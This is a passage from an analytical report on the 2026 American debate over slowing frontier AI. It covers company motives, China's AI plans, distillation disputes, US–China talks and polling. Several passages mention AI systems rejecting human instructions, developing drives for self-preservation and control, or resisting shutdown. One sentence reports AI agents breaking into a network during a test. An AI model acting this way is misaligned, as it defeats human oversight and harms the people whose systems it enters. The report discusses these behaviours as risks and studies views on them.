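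Sacks also thinks the danger is partly real. In 2025 he called loss of control a legitimate worry that people had "hyped up" beyond the evidence. Freedom Bunker also quotes him as saying that his biggest worry is a company training a superintelligence to think of itself as a new species, free to reject human instructions. This is a precautionary fear, though he raised it while criticising Anthropic.

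### Share sales and market position

Like the race-first camp, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is suspicious of the companies' motives, though he wants stricter regulation than Amodei does. He believes Amodei is sincere but thinks the worry comes second to commercial ambition, since it never led Anthropic to delay selling shares to the public. The sale went ahead in November at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). Karpf adds that every step of the September plan would benefit Anthropic, which was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it.

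OpenAI postponed its share sale. On the day of Amodei's essay, Altman told Fortune that going public in 2026 would be "ill-advised" given safety concerns. The delay was probably a small sacrifice for the company, because its chief financial officer had told employees a month earlier that a sale could come as early as 2027.

Lobbying is a more revealing test of companies because fewer people are watching. Alex Bores, the New York legislator, accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. In September, OpenAI publicly called for national safety requirements, including independent assessments. If Bores is right, either OpenAI had changed its policy very recently or it wanted audits only on terms it could influence.

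The evidence on Anthropic is more mixed. Rules that require audits and risk reports cost a small company proportionally more than a large one, as The American Conservative argues, so they would help Anthropic whether or not Amodei intends that. But a company that wanted regulation mainly to protect itself would have asked Congress to override state laws and shield it from lawsuits. In November Amodei argued against both. Sinha adds that the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in March, and that a company does not usually capture a regulator that is punishing it.

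Amodei was also working on the risks of AI in 2016, years before Anthropic existed. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) drew on long experience of corporate spin to conclude that the company's leaders were not faking their fears. Self-interest seems to explain the form of their proposals better than it explains their fears. It may help explain why Amodei asks to slow the race rather than end it, and why his first step was one Anthropic could take on its own terms.

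The charge is strongest where it concerns the evaluators. Karpf points out that supervisors work inside banks because the government requires it and can impose large fines. An AI company invites its evaluators and can withdraw their access, so they are in a weaker position. If they earn far less than the staff around them, many will eventually apply for jobs at the company. The American Conservative reports that METR, the non-profit Amodei named as an example, gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, for $1 billion over five years.

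This means outsiders have to take a good deal on trust, though it doesn't show that an evaluator has hidden anything. The law Amodei proposed in November would partly meet Karpf's objection, since companies could no longer refuse evaluators and the government would license those who test the models. But it would also create the compulsory system that Sacks opposes.

### How each side described the other

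Each side accused the other of letting money or rivalry override judgement. Pachocki called the idea of racing forward at all costs "absurd" once one takes the stakes seriously, and Coxon talked of gambling with lives. Among critics of the slowdown, Trump used the word "hoax", and Sacks, who had accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", now suggested that the call to slow down might be an "election-season psyop". Amodei complained that people had long accused Anthropic of hype, "doomerism" or regulatory capture for its warnings.

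The sides no longer matched the old political or professional divisions. Bernie Sanders and Tucker Carlson were both giving a hearing to people who feared superintelligence. Coxon considered the heads of AI companies reckless, while Sacks accused them of exaggerating the danger.

### Law and company practice in early December

By early December 2026 the debate had changed company practice more than the law. Congress had not passed a law to slow or license frontier AI. The White House had a secret, voluntary vetting system and an unenforceable accord, though the accord stated that "it may make sense to codify these steps" later. The United States had also set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei praised.

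Anthropic had evaluators in its offices, and OpenAI had committed to the same. Mowshowitz reports that neither company had provided everything "employee-like access" implied, because companies have trade secrets to protect and sharing them with outsiders is expensive and inconvenient. Anthropic had also agreed to wait briefly before using new models for research. No frontier company had agreed with a competitor to limit its rate of progress, so Amodei's second step had barely begun.

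## What China is doing and how Chinese commentators see the American debate

Scott Bessent has refused a pause on the grounds that China would not pause either, which assumes that China is racing towards the same goal. Transformer traces American fear of losing such a race to 2017, when the State Council published a plan for China to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Also in 2017, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and argued that OpenAI would need billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

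### Beijing's plans and spending

China's most comprehensive AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through as many industries as possible, much as the Internet+ programme of 2015 did for the internet, and its most urgent priorities are economic growth and China's demographic problems. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, does mention AGI, but only commits China to "explore development paths" for it. The usual Chinese term for AGI is less loaded than the English one, and translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence".

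Matt Sheehan, who studies China at the Carnegie Endowment, told Transformer that the Communist Party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals five years from now. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution similarly calls China "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled" in the think tank's podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026). He means that its leaders consider AI transformative and want it in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices, but are not fixated on building AI that matches every human ability.

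Published plans alone are weak evidence, because a government that wanted superintelligence might keep quiet about it. Money and computing power are harder to hide. Transformer finds no concerted move by Beijing to centralise the country's computing power, which a serious state AGI project would need. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI had raised about $2 billion from investors and its share sale, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a UN scientific panel's estimate that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 percent.

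China has also been slow to buy the chips it is allowed to have. Bessent said in November that there had been few Chinese orders for Nvidia's H200, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He attributed this to China's wish to build its own chip industry. A government that expected superintelligence within two or three years would probably buy every chip it could and leave self-sufficiency for later.

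But the low spending may be partly due to a lack of means. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that Chinese companies have too few advanced chips and too little capital to justify betting everything on scaling up. If that is the main reason, the strategy could change once China makes enough good chips of its own.

### Chinese companies and the distillation dispute

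Some Chinese companies have more ambitious goals for AI than their government does. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, but Chan doubts that this is the main goal of most Chinese founders. Chinese scientists also disagree about how to build it. Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, thinks true AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world, so bigger language models would not be enough.

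R. David Edelman, a former Obama administration official who appeared on the podcast with Chan, agreed that talk of a race oversimplifies matters. But he thought the idea was "more baked into the dynamic in China" than in the United States, where he believed politicians mostly use it to justify policies after the fact. He offered little evidence for this, but his view is a reason not to treat the race as a purely American invention.

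The gap in performance is much smaller than the gap in computing power. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which put the overall difference between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent. A difference in test scores is hard to convert into time. Edelman said estimates of the American lead range from three to 18 months.

American officials think Chinese companies have kept up partly by distillation, which means sending a stronger model a very large number of questions and training their own models to imitate the answers. A company can do this with only access to the product, without the stronger model's weights.

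In July 2026 US officials accused the Chinese company Moonshot of distilling its Kimi K3 model from Anthropic's Fable 5, and Bessent warned of sanctions. China's Commerce Ministry called the threats a "typical form of AI hegemony" (Arain, 2026, *China urges US to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI companies*). Fable 5 had come out only that June, so if the accusation is right, either distillation works very fast or much of Kimi K3's ability came from elsewhere.

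On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint statement accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting knowledge from American models "at an industrial scale". They listed which American systems each company had distilled and why. Bloomberg's *China ‘willing’ to hold AI talks with US despite row over models* (2026) reports that the companies did not respond to requests for comment. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on it. It also described distillation as common practice among AI developers worldwide and suggested that American companies may be distilling Chinese models. The ministry seems to be disputing that distillation is theft more than that it happened.

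The dispute is better evidence that Chinese companies are determined to keep up than that they are about to pull ahead. Imitating a stronger model can bring a company close to the leader cheaply, but it helps much less with overtaking the leader.

### Whether China has to be racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument for racing requires that China could reach superintelligence first, but not that it plans to. He expected the Communist Party to "wake up" to AGI, which implies that it had not done so in 2024. Governments often prepare for what a rival could do, because leaders can change their intentions much faster than anyone can build data centres or train engineers.

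China's intentions still affect the odds. In the expected-loss example with R at 60, slowing down alone was slightly worse than racing because it raised q, the chance that the rival is first, from 0.1 to 0.3. With the other numbers unchanged, slowing alone is better whenever it leaves q below 0.28. Someone who thinks China is able but not trying might easily put q below that, while someone who expects Beijing to change its mind as soon as the Americans slow down would put it higher.

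Marc Andreessen feared instead that China would export its use of AI for social control. China could do this without superintelligence, and a government that wants AI in every part of society seems more likely to do it. Evidence that Beijing cares mainly about adoption therefore does little to weaken his argument.

It also gives some support to David Sacks, who defined winning as getting the world to run on American technology. Edelman thinks China is repeating what it did with 5G mobile networks, where its strength in standards and manufacturing made American security officials worry about relying on foreign hardware. He says many American companies privately admit they are uncomfortable with Chinese open models but will use them anyway, because they can cost 5 percent as much as American ones.

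But a contest over adoption is a poor reason to reject safety rules for frontier models, because those rules apply to a handful of developers and would barely affect how quickly a factory or hospital starts using AI. The race argument against the rules is strongest if China is trying to build the most powerful model first, but there is less evidence for that than for a focus on adoption.

### How Chinese commentators see the two American camps

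In the week after Dario Amodei's September essay, the Global Times reported on the American debate over whether to slow AI development. Amodei had asked for slower progress and tighter chip controls. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, had said that the United States would lose its competitive edge over China under a moratorium. The Global Times argued that both men started from anxiety about Chinese competition, and it presented "slow down" and "no moratorium" as two forms of one effort to contain China and preserve American technological hegemony.

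Ma Jihua, a telecom industry expert, told the newspaper that a leader who finds it harder to stay ahead wants everyone else to slow down. He predicted that no company would slow down. Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade called the talk of runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not yet given them an overwhelming edge. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, thought Americans assume other countries would treat them the way Americans would treat other countries.

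They have a point about Amodei and Bessent, who both want to keep the American lead. Their account does not fit MIRI, which wants a worldwide halt that would stop American companies too. Ma's prediction was also too strong. OpenAI had temporarily slowed scaling up its models in August, and Anthropic later delayed its next model's pretraining, though neither gave up much.

The Global Times belongs to the group that publishes the Communist Party's main newspaper, People's Daily, and is known for its nationalism. Its articles are a fair guide to what the Party is happy for foreigners to read, but not statements of policy. The three experts work on telecoms and trade, and the paper doesn't quote any of them examining whether AI could escape human control.

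The Foreign Ministry, which does speak for the government, was more guarded. Asked about the calls for a slowdown, its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that everyone should promote open and inclusive AI development. He warned that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper efforts to govern AI well. He neither accepted nor rejected a slowdown, and his warning could apply to either American camp.

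Li Yuhua gives a more detailed Chinese account in *美国AI减速论暗战背后，又为中国设下“鸿门宴”* (2026), an essay that the business website Huxiu republished from a WeChat account. Li treats the American argument as a power struggle within the industry. In Li's account, Anthropic wants its safety work to become the industry standard, OpenAI needs time to earn back its investments, Elon Musk wants xAI to catch up, and venture capitalists such as Sacks fear that strict rules would shut out the start-ups they invest in. But Li acknowledges that the summer's break-ins gave the safety argument new support.

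The essay's title compares the call for a slowdown to the Hongmen banquet, a feast in 206 BC whose host, according to tradition, meant to have his guest killed. Li thinks the United States will invite China to join a shared slowdown and, if it refuses, accuse it of shirking responsibility for AI safety. If China accepts, the agreement may require model tests, monitoring of computing power and outside verification. American industry standards could then become the international template and limit how far China can catch up.

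This is one commentator's opinion, but if the objection is to American standards, China might accept tests it had helped write, which would give negotiators something to work on. China is already building its own institution for AI governance. Tanner and colleagues report that in July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the Chinese-backed World AI Cooperation Organization.

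### Precautionary views in China

Some prominent Chinese scientists also fear losing control of AI. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes the views of three of them. Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, published a paper with six colleagues in 2021 on the dangers of AGI, including the difficulty of understanding and controlling it. He signed the pause letter in 2023. By 2025 he preferred speeding up defences to slowing AI, saying that one should build stronger shields instead of blunting the spear.

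Zhou Bowen directs the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, which does some of China's best work on testing models for dangerous abilities. He argues that safety and capability should advance at the same rate, which he calls the "AI-45° Law" because a graph of one against the other would be a 45-degree line. This is close to pacing, although his laboratory also develops AI. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, one of the founders of AI research in China, said in 2022 that people had already lost control of AI while it was still rudimentary. He is also chief scientist at a company that sells AI security products, so he has a commercial reason to stress the danger.

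Chinese experts rarely contradict the Party in public, which makes their statements harder to interpret. But two of these three were speaking in Chinese to domestic audiences, so they were probably not mainly trying to influence foreign opinion. Scientists also have considerable freedom to give their own views where the leadership has not settled on one.

Chinese regulators have also taken up some of these concerns. Lee and Hedlin write in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that the Cyberspace Administration of China recently required safety tests and protections against loss of control. These rules are evidence against the assumption that only American companies face regulation, though they don't show how strictly officials enforce them.

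### Whether talk of a race makes one more likely

The idea that race rhetoric is itself dangerous is older than ChatGPT. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguish the risks of the rhetoric from those of an actual race. Either could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance or make conflict between states more likely. They suggest that researchers look for ways to describe AI development that encourage cooperation. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) argued that the "arms race" narrative gets the risks of AI wrong and adds new ones.

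Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh has since gone further, calling the race to decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling, according to a Transformer article by one of his co-authors. If American leaders believe that China is racing, they might speed up, restrict its access to chips and treat offers of talks with suspicion. Chinese leaders could then conclude that the United States is seeking a decisive weapon, and start the project that the Americans had feared.

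This process would not have to be very strong to change the result of the expected-loss example. With R at 60, racing has an expected loss of 24 and slowing alone has an expected loss of 25. If American racing pushed China to try harder, and so raised q under racing from 0.1 to above 0.125, slowing alone would become the better choice.

There is little direct evidence that this is happening, though one remark, reported second-hand, describes this kind of effect. Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, was at a meeting in Shanghai in 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant said that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

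Race-first advocates have a strong reply. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledged in 2018 that the rhetoric partly reflected real changes, including China's own announced goal of global leadership. Softer language would also do little to reassure Beijing while Chinese leaders can see American companies spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. And if talk of a race were enough to start one, nearly a decade of it should have had more effect, yet by Transformer's own account China still isn't racing to superintelligence.

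That last point weakens both the claim that the prophecy readily fulfils itself and the case for racing. If China has held back despite years of American provocation, the United States may have more time than race-first advocates think. The reply about data centres is harder to rebut. It suggests that American actions matter more than American speeches, so a government that stopped saying "race" but kept building at the same pace might change very little.

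### The US–China talks of 2026

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in May 2024, under President Biden. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* found no major substantive agreement in the public record of that meeting. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University points out in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that the governments then held no official AI dialogue for more than two years. Xiao thinks practical cooperation on safety can exist alongside competition.

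Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start a new dialogue on AI during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that officials held the first session in September as part of a round of trade talks in the United States.

During Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold another exchange on AI's risks and benefits in November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except for one term. The White House had said the two leaders agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name, but the Chinese text still called it AI.

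Neither agreement limits what anyone may build. As Xi left, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He said the United States led by a year or more and that he did not want to open up American AI to China. Xi said AI should "always be under human control". Ryan Hass of Brookings calculated that the two leaders had spent less than two hours in direct meetings, as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese leader Xi’s US visit delivers few breakthroughs* (2026).

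In a November speech, Bessent said he also expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). That would matter to the precautionary camp because Amodei had listed pre-release testing among possible subjects of an agreement with China, though exchanging methods would not oblige either country to use them.

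Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without a human involved. This goes further than Xi's understanding with Biden, which covered only nuclear weapons. Bessent insisted that the agreement had nothing to do with competition between the two countries, and that American companies needed to keep their lead. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at the same summit Trump opposed global rules that he thought could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. Beijing also opposed the new restrictions on renting chips to Chinese companies, which Washington had announced three days before the summit.

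The incident channel may carry little information at first. Lee and Hedlin point out that no federal law specifically requires American AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. The US government's main AI testing centre has an annual budget of $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. China's government has more power over its companies, but it divides AI safety work among several agencies and has no specialised central body for it.

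In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a permanent forum modelled partly on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. The two sides would use the forum to agree on definitions, share information routinely, set procedures for notifying each other of incidents, and review incidents afterwards. Agreeing on definitions may be the hardest part. If a Chinese company's agents broke into an American network during a test, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, the US government would have to decide whether to treat it as an accident or an attack.

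## Surveys and experiments on the camps and the framing

Letters, lobbying and essays show what the most active people think. Surveys can show whether other experts and the public split into the same camps, and experiments can test whether talk of a race with China changes people's minds.

### Experts on the size of the danger

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, and about 10 percent replied. Most of the AI safety researchers in the sample came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the work.

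Respondents rated how well they knew four ideas from machine learning and four from AI safety. They also rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). People who thought warnings of catastrophe were overstated were more likely to think that future AI would be a tool without goals of its own, that people could always switch off an AI that misbehaved, and that AGI should come soon. Others expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Field calls these two outlooks "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent".

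The clusters group statements, and it is less clear that the respondents themselves divide the same way. Field linked two statements if their correlation was at least 0.25, a level at which one answer accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in the other. In the survey, 43 percent of respondents agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, and 77 percent agreed that researchers should be concerned about them. At least a fifth must therefore have agreed with both statements, which belong to opposite clusters.

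Respondents who knew more about safety research were more worried. Field asked about scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Of the respondents who knew the idea well or fairly well, 15 percent thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Field also asked about instrumental convergence, the tendency of an AI with almost any goal to protect itself and seek power. This idea is central to MIRI's argument, but about 63 percent of respondents had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Those who knew it better were less likely to call the risks overstated, though the correlation was weak (−0.23).

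Field suspects that much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity, but it is equally possible that worried people have more reason to read about safety. Field's survey also included a small test of whether reading changes minds. Each respondent read one of four passages, including an excerpt from Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" and a baseline news article that did not discuss AGI or extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, but the result does not support the idea that sceptics only need to hear the arguments.

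Field did not ask about rivals. The closest question was when people should build AGI, with answers ranging from never to as fast as possible. But someone can want AGI quickly for reasons unrelated to China. One respondent raised the race unprompted, complaining that the United States was restricting AI while enemy nations were overtaking it.

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the exact points on which experts disagree. They used several language models to analyze 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, released between 2018 and 2026. The models broke down what guests said about AI into conclusions and the premises behind them, and filled in premises that guests had left unstated. Each premise was a present fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value. Two human reviewers checked 200 of these chains of reasoning and had no reservations about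 196.

On existential risk, the models identified 87 optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral conclusions. They compared 9,182 pairs of optimists and pessimists and found contradictions in 7,526. They then searched for root disagreements, which would remain even if the two speakers settled everything else.

| Kind of claim | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
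| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The guests disagreed mostly about what AI will do and why, and much less about present facts or values. For example, Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and thinks a world with many good AI systems could recover from failures. Yampolskiy expects AI systems to keep modifying themselves, and thinks there would be no second chance. In the expected-loss example, they disagree about p, the chance of catastrophe, but not about C, how bad it would be.

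The near absence of neutral conclusions is weaker evidence of two camps than it looks, because a podcast host has reason to invite people with strong opinions. Koçak and colleagues also compared what guests had said in separate interviews, so some of the contradictions might have disappeared if the guests had talked to each other.

This study did not measure attitudes to rivals either. Besides existential risk, it covered jobs and human relationships, and values accounted for a third of the disagreements the models found in the debate about relationships. A debate about racing might also involve more disagreement about values, because R, the harm of a rival's victory, depends on how much someone minds living under that rival's dominance. LeCun did address the race in one premise, that breakthroughs spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive advantage. He therefore doubts the main assumptions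 of both camps.

Disagreement over the size of the risk is different from disagreement over racing. Dario Amodei and Eliezer Yudkowsky would probably both fall under "AI as uncontrollable agent", but they disagree about whether anyone should build superintelligence soon.

### Whether the public falls into two camps

Pollsters have asked the American public about both fears. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, report on a June 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults. The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund and Good Ventures, a foundation closely tied to Open Philanthropy, paid for the survey. It included a statement that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this worsened an arms race, and another that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

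On average, people weakly agreed with both statements. The correlation between the two answers was −0.05, according to *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, the China chapter of the Center for the Governance of AI's report. Knowing someone's answer to one statement therefore barely helps predict their answer to the other. If the public had been divided into a camp for racing and a camp for restraint, the correlation would have been strongly negative.

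Later polls show the same overlap. In 2025 Gallup ran a survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Eric Schmidt founded to strengthen American competitiveness. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports that 80 percent of Americans wanted the government to keep safety rules even if AI developed more slowly, and 79 percent thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Together, these figures mean that at least 59 percent held both views.

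The AI Policy Institute, a research group that favours stricter AI rules, polled 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 (*AI Toplines*, 2026). It found that 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. When asked to choose a goal for AI policy, 71 percent preferred keeping AI from America's enemies and "maintaining America's strategic advantage", and 17 percent preferred giving developers the freedom to innovate. At least 53 percent must have both wanted proof of control and chosen strategic advantage as the goal. On these answers, a typical voter is closer to Amodei or to the China hawks in Congress than to MIRI or Marc Andreessen.

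Republicans and Democrats disagree more about international competition in AI than about controls on the technology itself. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 88 percent of Democrats and 83 percent of Republicans wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Support for export controls was 11 points higher among Republicans. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead in AI. The gap between age groups was larger, with 56 percent of people aged 65 and over holding this view, compared with 26 percent of those under 30.

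### Experiments with race framing

The 2018 survey also included an experiment. Everyone first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. One group then went straight to the two statements about investment and cooperation. Each of the other three groups first read a short news article:

- A nationalist article argued for heavy investment to stay ahead of China, and quoted a senior official of the National Security Council.
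- An article on the risks of an arms race warned that it could make a catastrophic war more likely, and quoted Elon Musk.
- An article on common humanity gave the same warning, but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Only the article quoting Musk clearly changed opinions. It reduced agreement with more military investment by 27 percent, and its readers were more likely to see investment and cooperation as incompatible. The nationalist article, which came closest to the race-first position, had little effect on opinions.

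The result is weaker evidence than it looks. Musk's and Hawking's articles carried much the same warning, so it is odd that only one of them had an effect. With three articles and two statements, there were six comparisons in which an effect could appear by chance. The experiment also could not measure the effect of introducing the idea of a race, because even the comparison group had just read that one was beginning. The statements were about weapons and cooperation, so the responses reveal little about whether people would give up safety rules for commercial AI.

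A poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative research group, is closer to the argument that lobbyists make. The group published it by July 2024. It asked people whether they preferred policies that limit rapid AI development in the United States or policies that allow it. It then asked whether the Chinese Communist Party becoming the world leader in AI was a greater risk to American safety than rapid development at home, and whether they trusted the party to keep an agreement limiting AI. Of those who answered, 43 percent thought Chinese leadership was the greater risk and 74 percent did not trust the party. Then came the original question again:

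| Preference | Before considering China | After considering China |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on rapid development | 66% | 50% |
| Rapid development | 19% | 33% |

This suggests that the race argument can change the answers of about one person in seven. But the poll had no comparison group that answered the question twice without hearing about China, and people who see the same question again after a warning can guess what the pollster is testing, so the argument's true effect may be smaller. The effect may also fade quickly, especially once people hear a reply. Even under these conditions, which favoured the race argument, supporters of limits outnumbered supporters of speed by 17 points.

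LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) summarises an experiment in which researchers and an AI think tank emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Some emails presented AI as a matter of technological competition, and others as a matter of ethics. The researchers measured interest by counting how many offices clicked on links, registered for a webinar and attended it. The two versions attracted about equal interest, regardless of the legislator's party. These measures don't show whether the emails persuaded anyone, but the result is a reason to doubt that politicians are especially drawn to arguments about competition.

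In a more recent experiment, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people in seven countries to judge proposed rules whose features varied at random. Respondents preferred proposals that put safety first to those that put innovation first. Support for regulating AI was highest in China, Britain and the United States. That counts against the claim that only Americans want to restrain AI, although the Chinese government has less need than an elected one to follow public opinion.

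No experiment from 2024 to 2026 appears to have randomly assigned some members of the public to hear about a race with China and others not to, and then measured their support for AI safety rules. Such an experiment would be cheap to run and would test the race argument's effect on that support far better than a poll that asks everyone the same question.

### Polls that ask people to choose

Several polls have asked Americans to choose between caution and speed. Fox News (2025) put the choice in terms of China, in a poll of registered voters carried out by a Democratic and a Republican firm. Five months later, Fox News asked a similar question without mentioning China (Balara 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* gives the results of a poll the firm published itself. The table shows the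 wording of each choice, shortened where long.

| Source | Sponsor, date and sample | Chose caution | Chose speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall | Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 2025, US adults | 80%: "maintain rules for AI safety and data security", even if AI develops more slowly | 9%: develop AI "as quickly as possible", even if this means fewer rules |
| Change Research | Change Research, March 2025, 2,299 voters | 62%: "strict rules to make AI safe and fair", even if they slow innovation | 20%: fewer rules to promote innovation and competitiveness, even if AI becomes riskier |
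| Fox News | Fox News, December 2025, 1,001 voters | 80%: "careful development to address potential risks and effects within the United States" | 19%: "rapid advancement to maintain a global lead ahead of China and other nations" |
| Balara | Fox News, May 2026, 1,002 voters | 80%: protecting the public interest | 19%: promoting innovation |
| AI Policy Institute | AI Policy Institute, June 2026, 1,007 likely voters | 69%: review advanced models "before release to check for serious risks" | 19%: avoid new review requirements and help American companies "develop AI quickly" |

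The surveys' sponsors have different interests, but respondents preferred caution by at least 42 points in every survey. The Gallup result is especially hard to attribute to its sponsor, the Special Competitive Studies Project, which exists to help the United States compete.

The two Fox News polls come closest to testing whether mentioning China matters, and their results were identical. They are not a proper experiment, because the wording also differed in other ways. In the months between the polls, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, which may also have made people more cautious. Still, if fear of China strongly affected voters, some sign of it should have appeared in December.

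The wording of these questions may inflate support for caution, however. Few people will object to "careful" development or to "protecting the public interest". In most of the polls, the stated downside of caution is slower innovation, which is milder than a Chinese victory. The Fox News question from December lists a lead over China as a benefit of fast development, but does not list losing that lead as a consequence of careful development.

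Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters in April 2026. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, by Swartz, reports that a majority preferred stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead. Republicans were less supportive than Democrats, but more of them favoured regulation than opposed it. Voters also want to stay ahead in AI. The firm's March 2025 survey found majorities for keeping the American lead and for slowing China's progress.

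People can also find the argument for speed reasonable without changing their minds. CISSM's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a University of Maryland survey in which respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but majorities in both parties still favoured all five of the survey's proposals for regulating AI.

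Voters' beliefs about who is ahead in the race complicate these findings. In Pew's June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, 36 percent thought China was ahead in developing AI, 12 percent thought the United States was, 18 percent thought they were about equal and 33 percent were unsure. Someone who thinks China already leads may see little American lead to protect and so choose caution. Telling that person that America is ahead could make the race argument more persuasive by giving them a lead to protect, or less persuasive by suggesting there is room to slow down.

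### How the wording moves the answer

A survey question with no trade-off can make the public look race-first. For *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), RAND asked 2,000 Americans how important it was, on a scale from 0 to 10, for their country to lead the world in AI. Seventy-two percent answered 6 or higher, and RAND concluded that the public broadly shared the White House's view of the race. But the question didn't mention a trade-off, so someone who answered 6 might still be unwilling to give up a safety test to stay ahead.

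Survey results also depend on which answers are counted together. Pew's figure of 43 percent, for people who think American leadership is extremely or very important, seems far below RAND's 72 percent. Adding the 34 percent who told Pew it was somewhat important brings the total to 77 percent. An accurate report of Pew's results could therefore make the race sound like either a minority concern or a national consensus, depending on which total it uses.

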